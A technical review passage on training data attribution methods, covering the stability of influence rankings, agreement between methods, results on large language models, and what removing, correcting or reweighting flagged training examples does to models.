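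Small shifts in score matter most when models are close together or near the top of the scale. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a task on which leading models now get more than 90% of items right, so wrong labels can account for much of the remaining error. In HH-RLHF, correcting the test labels raised the accuracy of one unchanged model from 68.5% to 69.2%. Song and colleagues found that language models' answers differed from the original label on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73 to 83% of the pairs that Gemini flagged as mislabeled. Some of this agreement with Gemini may come from shared biases.

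## Whether the rankings repeat across runs, models and methods

Training a neural network involves chance because the order of the training examples, and often the initial weights, are random. Suppose an auditor reads the ten most influential training examples for a wrong prediction and suspects that they taught the model a misleading cue. A colleague then retrains the model on the same data with another random seed and gets ten different examples. The first list may reflect that training run more than the dataset, and editing its examples may not improve the next model.

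Most studies of this problem use two measures, rank correlation and top-10% overlap. Rank correlation compares the positions of all training examples in two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed. Top-10% overlap is the share of examples in the top tenth of one ranking that are also in the top tenth of the other, which averages 10% for unrelated rankings. The overlap matters more to someone who reads only the top of the list. But the top tenth of MNLI's training set is about 39,000 pairs, so even a high overlap does not guarantee that the first ten examples will match.

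### Influence on another item

An artifact search relies on estimates of how much training examples influence some other item. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether such estimates are accurate, not whether they repeat. They trained networks on a small dataset of flower measurements, so that they could compute the Hessian exactly, and compared the estimates with the effects of retraining from the finished parameters. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it was also lower for deeper networks. They attribute this partly to the sharper curvature of deeper networks, which makes the influence formula's linear approximation less accurate.

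K and Søgaard measured repeatability directly. They trained small image classifiers on 800 to 1,000 images to tell two handwritten characters apart (0 and 1, or A and B). They changed the initial weights, the order of the data, or the batch size (the number of examples per training step) between runs. The ranges below cover both pairs of characters and all three changes.

| Method | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
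|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.00 to 0.12 | 10 to 27% |
| Influence functions | 0.00 to 0.07 | 26 to 33% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.83 to 0.95 | 56 to 79% |
| Representer points | 0.90 to 0.98 | 62 to 84% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 to 0.93 | 59 to 82% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.82 to 0.96 | 35 to 72% |

For influence functions, the correlation is close to zero, although the overlap is about three times what chance would give. This could happen if the same examples get large scores in every run but the signs of the scores change. An example that moves between the top and bottom of the ranking adds to the overlap in some pairs of runs, while its effects on the average correlation cancel out. Someone looking for artifacts would then find that the same example is supporting in one run and opposing in another. K and Søgaard used the exact inverse Hessian, so errors from an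 approximate solver can't explain the result, but they found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot.

Leave-one-out retraining was just as unstable, so errors in the estimates are not the only cause. These classifiers were 95 to 100% accurate, and deleting one image probably changed the loss by less than it varied between two training runs. The more stable methods compare gradients or representations in a finished model or at checkpoints, without retraining.

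K and Søgaard's result may be too pessimistic for BERT, since their networks started from random weights and fine-tuned models start from the same pretrained ones. However, even a small change in training order can affect influence scores. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on handwritten digits, swapping only the order of two images of the digit 1. One of the images had a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower score when it appeared later.

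An auditor looking for artifacts can tolerate some of this instability, because only the cue has to recur across runs, not the individual examples. Many MNLI pairs support the word-overlap rule, so two runs could return entirely different pairs that show the same pattern. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) offers some support for this from tabular-data models trained on artificial tasks. Summing the scores of all tasks generated by the same mechanism raised the stability of influence scores across seeds and checkpoints from 0.85 to 0.91, but raised the stability of representation similarity only from 0.70 to 0.72.

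Patterns do not always recur either. When K and Søgaard planted a trigger in 100 training images, the scores of those images varied a lot among 20 models trained on the same data. An auditor who suspects a cue should therefore count how often it occurs in the lists of influential examples from several runs.

### Self-influence

Label checks usually use self-influence scores. Bejan and colleagues fine-tuned LongT5 twice on Natural Questions, changing the random seeds and batch size together. They also compared models of different sizes and designs, and recorded churn, the share of test items that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. Each pair of figures in the table gives the top-10% overlap and the rank correlation for influence functions computed on the first, last or all layers.

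| Difference between the models | Churn | First layers | Last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run only | 8.6% | 78%, 0.78 | 88%, 0.93 | 78%, 0.80 |
| 220 or 770 million parameters | 12.8% | 68%, 0.63 | 42%, 0.43 | 68%, 0.62 |
| Global or local attention | 13.5% | 61%, 0.59 | 42%, 0.29 | 60%, 0.59 |

The type of attention determines whether the model can use summaries of the whole text at each position or only nearby words. Changing the attention type or the model's size made the lists much less similar, especially for the last layers, which had been the most consistent between runs. A list of suspicious labels therefore partly reflects the model that produced it. Someone cleaning a dataset for many users could compute the list with two different models and start with the items on both. Bejan and colleagues conclude that unstable predictions contribute to unstable scores,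 though their evidence comes from only three pairs of models.

We have a mathematical reason to expect self-influence to be steadier than influence on another item. If we split the gradients along the directions of curvature, the influence of *z* on *t* is a sum of terms *g*ᵢ(*z*)*g*ᵢ(*t*)/*h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is the curvature in direction *i*. Some terms are positive and others negative, so the total can be a small difference between large numbers. In self-influence, every term is *g*ᵢ(*z*)²/*h*ᵢ, which is never negative if the curvature is positive, so the terms cannot cancel.

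Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.1. The gradient of *z* is (2, 0.6) and that of *t* is (1, −0.3). The influence of *z* on *t* is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so *z* is slightly helpful. If the second curvature is 0.08 in another run, the influence becomes 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, and *z* is now harmful. The self-influence of *z* rises only 12%, from 7.6 to 8.5.

The experiments do not isolate this effect. Besides switching to self-influence, Bejan and colleagues used text instead of images, started from pretrained weights, and used a version of influence functions that keeps only the 30 directions with the largest curvature. Leaving out the flatter directions should also make the scores steadier. When they trained a translation model from scratch on Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of web text, the correlation between runs was still 0.73 to 0.77, but the overlap was only 41 to 51%. For TracIn,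 the correlations for self-influence (0.87 to 0.95) are hardly higher than K and Søgaard's for influence on other items (0.83 to 0.95), so the advantage of self-influence may be specific to methods that use the inverse Hessian.

A list can be stable across runs and still be unhelpful. Self-influence missed natural label errors in Natural Questions, and repeating the run would probably not have found them.

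### What averaging over runs buys

The obvious remedy is to train several models and average the scores. If two single runs have a correlation of *r*, and each run is a shared signal plus independent noise of the same size, the correlation between two averages of *k* runs is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between runs is *r* = 0.6, averaging five runs raises it to 0.88. If *r* = 0.01, reaching 0.9 would take about 890 runs. Averaging thus helps most when the runs already agree somewhat.

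K and Søgaard's results follow this pattern. They compared the average scores of one set of 20 models with those of another 20. For representer points, the top-10% overlap rose from 68 to 93% on the digits and from 62 to 83% on the letters. For TracIn, it rose from just over 60% to just over 80% on both. For influence functions, it stayed at 29% on the digits and went from 25 to 27% on the letters.

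*SCARV* (2026) tests averaging on text datasets that contain duplicates and paraphrases. Its method scores each training example in several runs, moves the scores of near-duplicates closer together and takes the median over the runs. The scores measure how well the model fits each example, so the results are relevant to label checking. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on four tasks including MNLI, single runs had an average correlation of 0.893. The full method with five runs raised it to 0.943, but the best simple averages of scores or ranks reached 0.975, close to the 0.977 that the formula predicts. Grouping near-duplicates was mainly useful with one or two runs. With three or more, a simple average performed best in all 18 settings tested.

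Averaging made the lists of flagged examples more consistent without finding many more errors. In a test with a simple classifier of film-review sentences, the overlap between lists rose from 26% for single runs to 43% for the median of five runs and 47% for the full method. The AUC for finding wrong labels rose only from 0.68 for single runs to 0.72 for the median and 0.69 for the full method. *SCARV* also reports that rankings could remain very stable even when the groups of "near-duplicates" were random, so a stable ranking is not evidence that a method has grouped the right examples.

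A method can also give repeatable rankings without finding the right causes. In K and Søgaard's test, with scores averaged over 20 models, every method scored the images with the planted trigger highest when the characters were digits. When the characters were letters, only TracIn and the gradient cosine did. Representer points failed on the letters even though they were among the most repeatable methods.

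An average also hides differences between runs that may matter to the user. Panda and colleagues give the example of two harmful training items. Removing either one raises accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points, but the first does so in every run, while the second raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten. Someone who plans to retrain once is better off removing the first item, while someone who will train many models and keep the best may gain more by removing the second. Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with an item from models trained without it. To avoid hundreds of training runs, they estimate this from the gradients at successive steps of a single run. In their test on handwritten digits, the examples this method selected were more consistent across seeds than those selected by influence functions,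 TracIn or TRAK.

Averaging over models suits label checking, because a wrong label is a fault in the dataset regardless of which model is trained on it. It requires more care when searching for artifacts behind one model's wrong prediction, since some other models may get that item right. Averaging over only the runs that make the same mistake would keep the list of influential examples relevant to that mistake.

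### Agreement between methods

Methods that each give repeatable rankings can still disagree with one another. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared how the methods ranked 500 training examples for 100 test items, using BERT models trained on film-review sentences and on MNLI. Influence functions agreed closely with the gradient dot product, and relative influence with the gradient cosine, so the Hessian made little difference. Rankings based on representation similarity correlated only modestly with those from the gradient methods.

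Part of this disagreement comes from how the methods define influence. If a training example is almost identical to the test item but has the opposite label, similarity methods rank it at the top, while gradient methods rank it at the bottom because it opposes the prediction. Someone checking labels is looking for exactly this kind of example and will miss it if they read only the top of a gradient ranking. Someone looking for artifacts might want to see both the examples that support the prediction and those that oppose it, as Han and colleagues' study of lexical overlap showed.

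Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran a randomised-model test, which compares a method's ranking of training examples in the trained model with its ranking in a model with random weights. If the two rankings are similar, the method's ranking cannot depend much on what the model learned. On the film-review sentences, the correlation was −0.30 for influence functions, −0.29 for the gradient dot product and −0.22 for representer points. It was −0.02 for relative influence and the gradient cosine, and between 0.01 and 0.06 for the similarity measures. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that gradient methods without normalisation may be inferior. The evidence for this comes from one dataset, because on MNLI all methods had correlations between 0.00 and 0.05. A negative correlation is also harder to interpret than a positive one.

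The randomised-model test is useful alongside repeated runs. A method that sorted training examples by length would give the same list every time but fail this test. A random ordering would pass it, but the list would change from run to run.

The most extensive comparison so far, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, covers 12 methods and seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or shared words. The rank correlations were considerably lower than those reported in 2021, and they were negligible between methods that use gradients and methods that use embedding models. The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing gives 50%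 accuracy. Accuracy rarely exceeded 65% for methods of different types, and it consistently exceeded 75% only for pairs of the same type.

Even these figures may overstate the agreement. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in opposite orders also count as predicting each other well. This may be why influence functions and plain gradient similarity predicted each other well even though their rankings were almost uncorrelated.

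To see what the methods retrieve, the researchers read the five nearest training examples in 60 comparisons between methods. BM25, a standard keyword search, often matched wording that recurred throughout a dataset, such as instructions to adopt a persona. Gradients and embedding models more often returned examples with a similar structure or type of answer, even when they shared few keywords. On mathematics and programming tasks, the methods tended to agree on examples that broke the problem down in a similar way. However, the retrieved examples were not always related in meaning. Some lists mixed refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which have little in common except that the model is not solving a task.

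Someone looking for artifacts could use keyword search to expose repeated templates with little compute, but it is unlikely to group examples by an abstract cue such as lexical overlap. A pattern that appears in the lists of two unrelated methods is less likely to be a quirk of either. The readings cover only the queries where two methods agreed most or least, so they cannot show how common each kind of match is.

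### Performance on large language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets of 1,000 examples. The first contained sentences that each expressed one of five emotions, the second covered ten ways of transforming a sentence, and the third covered ten kinds of arithmetic problem. For each test item, they counted a method as successful if the training example it ranked highest belonged to the same class.

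| Method | Emotions, Llama-2 | Emotions, Mistral | Transformations, Llama-2 | Transformations, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 27% | 44% | 14% | 54% |
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | 27% | 44% | 15% | 54% |
| Influence functions (DataInf) | 33% | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Representation similarity | 89% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

On the arithmetic problems, every method reached at least 94%. In a separate test, the gradient methods did worse as the target examples became rarer. Llama-2 had learned from 20 harmful examples to comply with harmful requests. When these examples made up half of the fine-tuning data, the gradient dot product identified a harmful example 95% of the time, but when they made up 8%, it did so only 0.1% of the time. Representation similarity stayed at about 98%.

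The class test favours similarity, because it assumes that the most influential example is of the same kind as the test item. K and Søgaard reject this assumption. A model that learns to recognise cats also needs pictures without cats, and these can influence its predictions just as much. A low score on the class test therefore shows that influence functions retrieve similar examples poorly, but they may still judge influence correctly. The test with harmful examples is less open to this objection, since the model complied with almost no harmful requests before it saw those examples.

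Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results:

- Damping overwhelms the Hessian. If the loss is almost flat in most directions, the damped inverse is close to a constant times the identity matrix, and influence functions reduce to the gradient dot product. The nearly identical first two rows of the table support this.
- Gradients are unreliable when it is unclear whether fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while that of representation similarity remained high.
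- Changes in parameters do not necessarily reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless or on harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters equally far, but only the harmful data made it comply with most harmful requests.

The third argument is the weakest, because the influence formula also accounts for the direction in which the parameters move. Two parameter changes of equal size can affect the model's behaviour very differently, and the formula can in principle distinguish them.

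*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes it harder for methods to score well just by picking similar text. In one task, a method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds safe refusals of toxic requests, which look much like the unsafe examples. In another task, a method must find the training texts behind a fact in the model's output. The researchers replaced names in those texts, for example Microsoft with Google, so that methods could not find them by matching words. For the unsafe examples, the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. For the facts, it gives the share of supporting texts ranked in the top 50.

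| Method | Unsafe, Llama-3.1 8B | Unsafe, with refusals, Llama-3.1 8B | Facts, Pythia 1B | Facts, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | – | – | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Representation similarity was almost perfect without the refusals but did worse with them, because the unsafe examples and the refusals share a topic and differ in the response. In much the same way, a wrongly labelled item and its correctly labelled neighbours share a text and differ in the label. Similarity alone is therefore useful for collecting the items an annotator should compare, but poor at deciding which of them is wrong. A safety classifier's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 when the refusals were added,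 because it classifies each conversation by its own content.

For facts, Jiao and colleagues conclude that gradient methods beat simpler ones once matching words no longer helps. The Pythia results clearly support this, but on the largest model gradient cosine only tied with representation similarity, and the gradient dot product did worse than keyword search. No method was best at every task. Normalised scores were more reliable than dot products for both unsafe examples and facts, as they had been for lexical overlap in BERT.

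## What retraining shows: removing, correcting or reweighting the flagged examples

A ranking of training examples can be the same in every run and still list examples that had no effect on the prediction. The direct test is to change the training data, retrain the model and compare the two models. Researchers have used this test to check whether the retrieved examples affect the prediction, and whether removing, correcting or reweighting the flagged examples improves the model.

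### Removing the top of the list

Han and colleagues ran this test on their BERT models for film-review sentiment and NLI. For each test item, they removed 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples, retrained the model and measured how its confidence in the prediction changed. The table shows the average change in percentage points over five random seeds.

| Examples removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
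| Most supportive | −6.0 | −11.6 |
| Most opposing | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| Random | −1.7 | +0.1 |

The most supportive examples clearly mattered, but the evidence that the opposing ones did is much weaker. In NLI, removing the opposing examples raised confidence by 2.0 points, with an uncertainty of 1.4, and removing examples with almost no influence also raised it by 1.0.

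A change in label balance may explain part of the drop in the first row. Examples that support a prediction usually share its label, so removing 1,000 of them makes that label rarer. If all the removed MNLI pairs were entailments, the share of entailments would fall from about 33% to 26%. A model that adjusted fully to the new share would lower a probability of 0.90 to about 0.86, and one of 0.70 to about 0.62. Removing random pairs with the predicted label would therefore be a stricter control than removing random pairs with any label.

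Rajani and colleagues measured the accuracy of the whole model instead of its confidence in single predictions. They retrieved the 16 nearest neighbours of each pair in their SNLI sample and removed the most frequently retrieved pairs from the training data. Removing the top 10% lowered BERT's accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 1.2 for random removal. Raising the share to 30% lowered accuracy by another 6 points, compared with 4 for random pairs, so removing pairs further down the list differed much less from removing random ones. The result shows that frequently retrieved pairs matter to the model in general, but not that the neighbours of a particular input caused its prediction.

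Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared several methods on 50 random test items per dataset. They removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples for each item and measured the change in the probability of the original prediction:

| Ranking method | Film reviews, top 50 | Film reviews, top 500 | MNLI, top 50 | MNLI, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.03 | −0.54 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
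| Cosine similarity | −0.07 | −0.43 | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Dot product of representations | −0.06 | −0.51 | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| Influence functions | −0.05 | −0.53 | −0.04 | −0.41 |
| Relative influence (RIF) | −0.07 | −0.54 | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.06 | −0.52 | −0.02 | −0.45 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.08 | −0.53 | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Representer points | −0.11 | −0.49 | −0.00 | −0.23 |

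With 500 examples removed, every method did far better than random removal, and similarity was about as effective as gradients on the film reviews. On MNLI, influence functions and the gradient dot product had the largest effect at 500, but at 50 only the similarity methods clearly beat random removal. The results at 50 matter more to someone who will read only a short list of flagged examples.

The removal test and the lexical-overlap test favour different methods. Removing the top 500 pairs by influence functions changed MNLI predictions more than removing the top 500 by cosine similarity. Yet the top ten pairs by influence functions had hardly more lexical overlap than random pairs. Examples can therefore affect a prediction without helping a reader see why.

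Jiao and colleagues applied the same test to the training texts in which they had swapped names. They removed the ten highest-ranked texts for each name and retrained. The new model repeated the altered facts less often, and removing the texts ranked highest by attribution methods lowered the rate more than removing those picked by simpler baselines. But Rosser and Lee found that most of the behaviours they traced in OLMo remained after they removed the flagged examples.

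### What removing a group leaves open

*GUDA* (2026), which studies image-generating models, uses "counterfactual" only for a comparison between models trained with and without a group of examples. It does not claim to identify the cause of a single output, partly because a few members of the group may account for the whole effect, or none may matter on its own, as with duplicates.

The suspected cue is even harder to isolate. Removing 1,000 entailment pairs with high word overlap also removes their labels, topics, lengths and genres. A drop in confidence shows that something about these pairs mattered, but it may not be the overlap.

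A more precise test changes only the cue, in this case the word overlap between premise and hypothesis. The investigator could reword the hypotheses of the retrieved pairs to reduce the overlap, keep the labels and retrain. A second model, trained with the same number of rewrites that preserve the overlap, would serve as a control. The investigator could also add high-overlap pairs labelled non-entailment until overlap no longer predicts the label. If overlap caused the prediction, confidence in entailment should fall for test items with high overlap and change little for the others. Goodfire used a similar design when it swapped the preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs, which changed the labels but not the texts.

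Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to edit their test items. They instruct it not to replace a cue with a near-synonym, and they list other known cues that it must not introduce. Edited training data needs the same precautions, since the counterfactual version of SNLI weakened one cue and strengthened another.

### Training a model to disregard a known cue

Han and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Influence Tuning*, used influence scores during training to make a model rely less on a cue. If a model ignores a cue, training examples with and without it should have the same influence on a given prediction, provided that their labels are the same. The method enforces this in four steps:

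1. Choose a training example as a probe.
2. Choose a few examples that share both its label and its cue, and a few that share only its label.
3. Compute the influence of each on the probe by gradient cosine, and average the scores within each group.
4. Square the difference between the two averages, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce it.

This step alternates with ordinary fine-tuning. Han and Tsvetkov tested the method with BERT on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to distinguish short sentences from long ones, and a misleading prefix ("Negative." or "Positive.") matched the label in 90% of the training items but only half of the test items. In the second, the label depended on whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the misleading cue was the order of "the" and "a". The table shows test accuracy.

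| Training method | Sentence length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning on data without the cue | 85.0% | – |

Adversarial training penalises the model when a second classifier can recover the cue from its representations. Embedding tuning is a simpler version of influence tuning that uses only the last-layer weights for the probe's label. For examples with the same label, the cosine similarity of their gradients then equals that of their representations, so the method just brings these representations closer together, whatever cue they carry.

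Influence tuning can repair a model only after someone has found the artifact and marked which training examples contain it. With only 5 to 20% of the training data marked, both versions beat ordinary fine-tuning. On the verb task, however, several results fell below adversarial training with all the training data marked, and the averages leave out runs that failed to fit the training data.

Self-influence can also help against a known cue. A model that has learned to associate negation with contradiction will treat an entailment with a negated hypothesis much like a label error. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses this resemblance to correct models that an earlier method, JTT, had already made less biased. On MNLI, with items divided into six groups by label and presence of negation, accuracy in the worst group rose by 3.4 points. In CivilComments, a dataset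 of toxic and harmless comments, the cue was the mention of a group such as women or Muslims, and the gain was 14.8 points.

The same resemblance makes it risky to delete every example with high self-influence, because the deleted examples may include the few that contradict an artifact. In MNLI, few pairs contradict the word-overlap rule, and deleting them would leave even less evidence against it in the training data.

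### Filtering by influence

Kocijan and Bowman (2020) tried to improve a RoBERTa model by filtering its training data. They estimated the influence of every SNLI training pair on the loss for MNLI's validation set and kept only the helpful pairs, about 40% of the data. Accuracy on that validation set dropped sharply. Keeping only the harmful pairs had a similar effect. Both subsets did much worse than random subsets. Pairs from the middle of the ranking did about as well as random ones or slightly better, but no subset beat the full training set.

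Kocijan and Bowman found no explanation in the training settings or in the examples themselves. Influence scores estimate the effect of a small change to a finished model, and removing 60% of the data is a very large change. This mismatch may explain why the scores were useless, but not why they were worse than chance. The two ends of the ranking may also contain many unusual examples with large gradients, which would make either end a poor training set on its own.

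Bejan and colleagues removed the training examples with the highest self-influence, with mixed results. The table shows the best filtered result from three choices of layers, so the comparison slightly favours filtering. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Question-answering scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly, and toxic-comment scores are accuracy.

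| Training data | Test data | Removed | All data | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl (web translations) | News translations | 90% | 21.4 | 30.5 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 10% | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 2% | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 5% | 16.1 | 19.0 |
| Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia comments | 5% | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | 10% | 95.3 | 95.4 |

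Paracrawl is an extreme case, since Bejan and colleagues consider more than 90% of it noise. Filtering the two question datasets lowered scores on their own test sets. But a model trained on filtered Natural Questions did better on TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia enthusiasts.

### When the test set contains the same errors

Bejan and colleagues suspect that a test set from the same source as the training data hides the benefit of filtering. A model can learn systematic errors from the training data and then score higher by repeating them on the test set.

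Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and 100 of them have the wrong label because of a faulty guideline. Model A was trained on data with the same fault. It answers 810 of the other 900 items correctly and repeats the wrong label on 90 of the 100. Model B was trained on corrected data. It answers 828 of the 900 correctly and gives the right answer on 90 of the 100.

| | Score on the faulty labels | Score on corrected labels |
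|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Model B | 83.8% | 91.8% |

Correcting the training data has made the model almost 10 points better, but its measured score has dropped by more than 6.

Random errors in the test set do less damage, because no model can learn to predict them. They make a real gain look smaller but do not turn it into a loss. With two labels and a share *e* of wrong test labels, a true accuracy of *a* appears as *a*(1 − 2*e*) + *e*. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a real gain of 5 points appears as 4.

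Shared errors may not be the main reason for the results on Natural Questions. In the expert-checked sample, none of the wrong labels ranked in the top fifth by self-influence, so the filter probably removed few of them. The score could have dropped because the filter removed difficult but useful examples. The gain on TriviaQA might then come from removing questions that are specific to Natural Questions.

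Nahum and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring the AUC of nine models on samples from four fact-checking datasets, using both the original and corrected labels. The two models fine-tuned on data with the original labels scored lower on the corrected labels. One of them, DeBERTa-v3, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. All seven language models used without fine-tuning scored higher, with GPT-4 rising from 0.81 to 0.93.

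We would expect this if fine-tuning had taught the two models the annotators' mistakes. However, experts rechecked only items where a group of language models disagreed with the original label, which exaggerates the contrast. The size of such shifts still matters when evaluating a cleaned training set. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, correcting the test labels alone raised the accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 points, more than most of the gains from cleaning training data.

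### Reweighting the data during training

A fixed filter either keeps or discards each item, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Bejan and colleagues therefore also divided the training items into 10 or more equal groups by self-influence and let an algorithm choose which group to draw from at each step, so it could use a group more or less often as training went on. The algorithm received a reward when the chosen items reduced the loss or when their gradients pointed in the same direction as those of validation items.

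| Training data | All data | Filtered | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl (BLEU) | 21.4 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| Natural Questions (exact match) | 59.1 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Wikipedia comments (F1) | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.6 |

For Paracrawl, the algorithm soon stopped using the 92% of items with the highest self-influence, which is close to the share removed by the best fixed filter. For the Wikipedia comments, it used the highest group heavily throughout training and still improved the score, so high self-influence was a poor reason to delete those comments. Bejan and colleagues did not get the same gains when they grouped questions by simpler signs of difficulty, such as length or rare words.

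The improvements on Natural Questions and the Wikipedia comments depend on the number of groups. With 25 groups instead of 10, the scores were 59.2 and 67.6 respectively, hardly better than with ordinary training. Adaptive choice removes the need to find a cut-off, but it requires choosing settings such as the number of groups.

### Correcting labels instead of deleting items

If an item's text is sound, correcting its label preserves information that deletion would lose. Nahum and colleagues compared the two approaches on DeBERTa-v3, using items flagged by language models rather than by influence scores. When the models were highly confident that a label was wrong, flipping it worked better than deleting the item, and the best versions raised the AUC by up to 4%. Nahum and colleagues had corrected the test labels, so errors shared by the training and test sets could not hide this gain. With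 randomly chosen items, deletion did less harm than flipping. Automatic correction therefore makes sense only if the flags are precise.

*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) suggests that some label corrections improve a model more than others, so the number of correct labels is not all that matters. Classifiers trained on data corrected by its method, CANOLA, had macro-F1 scores about 10% higher than those trained on the corrupted data. In one case, however, a classifier trained on data corrected by a rival method scored about 5% higher still.

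Influential examples can also supply the new label. In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on one part of a dataset and found the most influential examples in that part for each item in another. They then chose the item's label by a vote of those examples' labels. This changed about 5% of labels in six datasets for tasks such as detecting hate speech and sarcasm, and they continued fine-tuning on the revised items. When more influential examples had more weight in the vote, macro-F1 was 1.0 to 4.1 points higher than with the same two-stage training without new labels.

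On such subjective tasks, changing a label does not necessarily correct it. For example, the vote changed "make nazi scum lose their jobs" from normal to offensive, which annotators could reasonably dispute. A vote changes unusual labels to match the majority, which can raise the score even if the majority's convention is wrong, provided that the test set follows the same convention.

Banerjee and colleagues also had people recheck only the model-generated labels that harmed predictions on validation items, which were 7 to 21 labels per dataset. Accuracy rose by 0 to 4 points but remained 1.5 to 7 points below that of models trained entirely on human labels. With 500 test items, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 2 points, so most of these gains could be due to chance, and 17 corrections alone seem unlikely to raise accuracy by 4 points.

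### Results from 2025 and 2026

Filtering by influence has had mixed results on larger language models. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B to predict which of two summaries people preferred. They ranked about 8,500 training pairs by their average influence on 100 validation pairs. Removing the most harmful 10% raised accuracy by 1.5%, but the gain was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. They left out the texts being summarised to save computation, so the model could not have learned some of the preferences for the right reason.

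Removing helpful pairs had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to roughly 56% when the 30% ranked most helpful by influence functions were removed, and to chance when the ranking used gradient similarity. Han and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry in BERT. A drop in accuracy after removing the most helpful examples is therefore little evidence that the most harmful ones are worth deleting.

In Vitel and Chhabra's tests with flipped labels, filtering helped Mistral 7B but not Llama-3.2 1B. Removing every flipped label also did not always produce the best model. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, RoBERTa sometimes did better after influence filtering that left some of them in.

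The largest recent gains are on image datasets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction of each example's gradient with the average direction for each label, and flags the example if it fits a different label better. In 22 tests with wrong labels from people, web searches or random changes, retraining without the flagged images raised accuracy by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than 2 points. On datasets with clean labels, the method removed at most 1.2% of the images, and accuracy barely changed.

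For 11 of these tests, Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which images to remove. Average accuracy was 90.2% when they removed the images their method flagged and 85.8% when they removed the same number based on training loss. Confident learning reached 90.3%, but it needed four extra training runs and removed up to 2.8 times as many images.

For text, Li and colleagues tested how well the method detects wrong labels but did not retrain the models. It did better than self-influence, which was close to chance once the models had fitted the wrong labels. But when they flipped 40% of the labels in three language tasks, including MNLI, the method flagged only 1 to 12% of the items in most tests. Retraining without those items would have left most of the wrong labels in the data.
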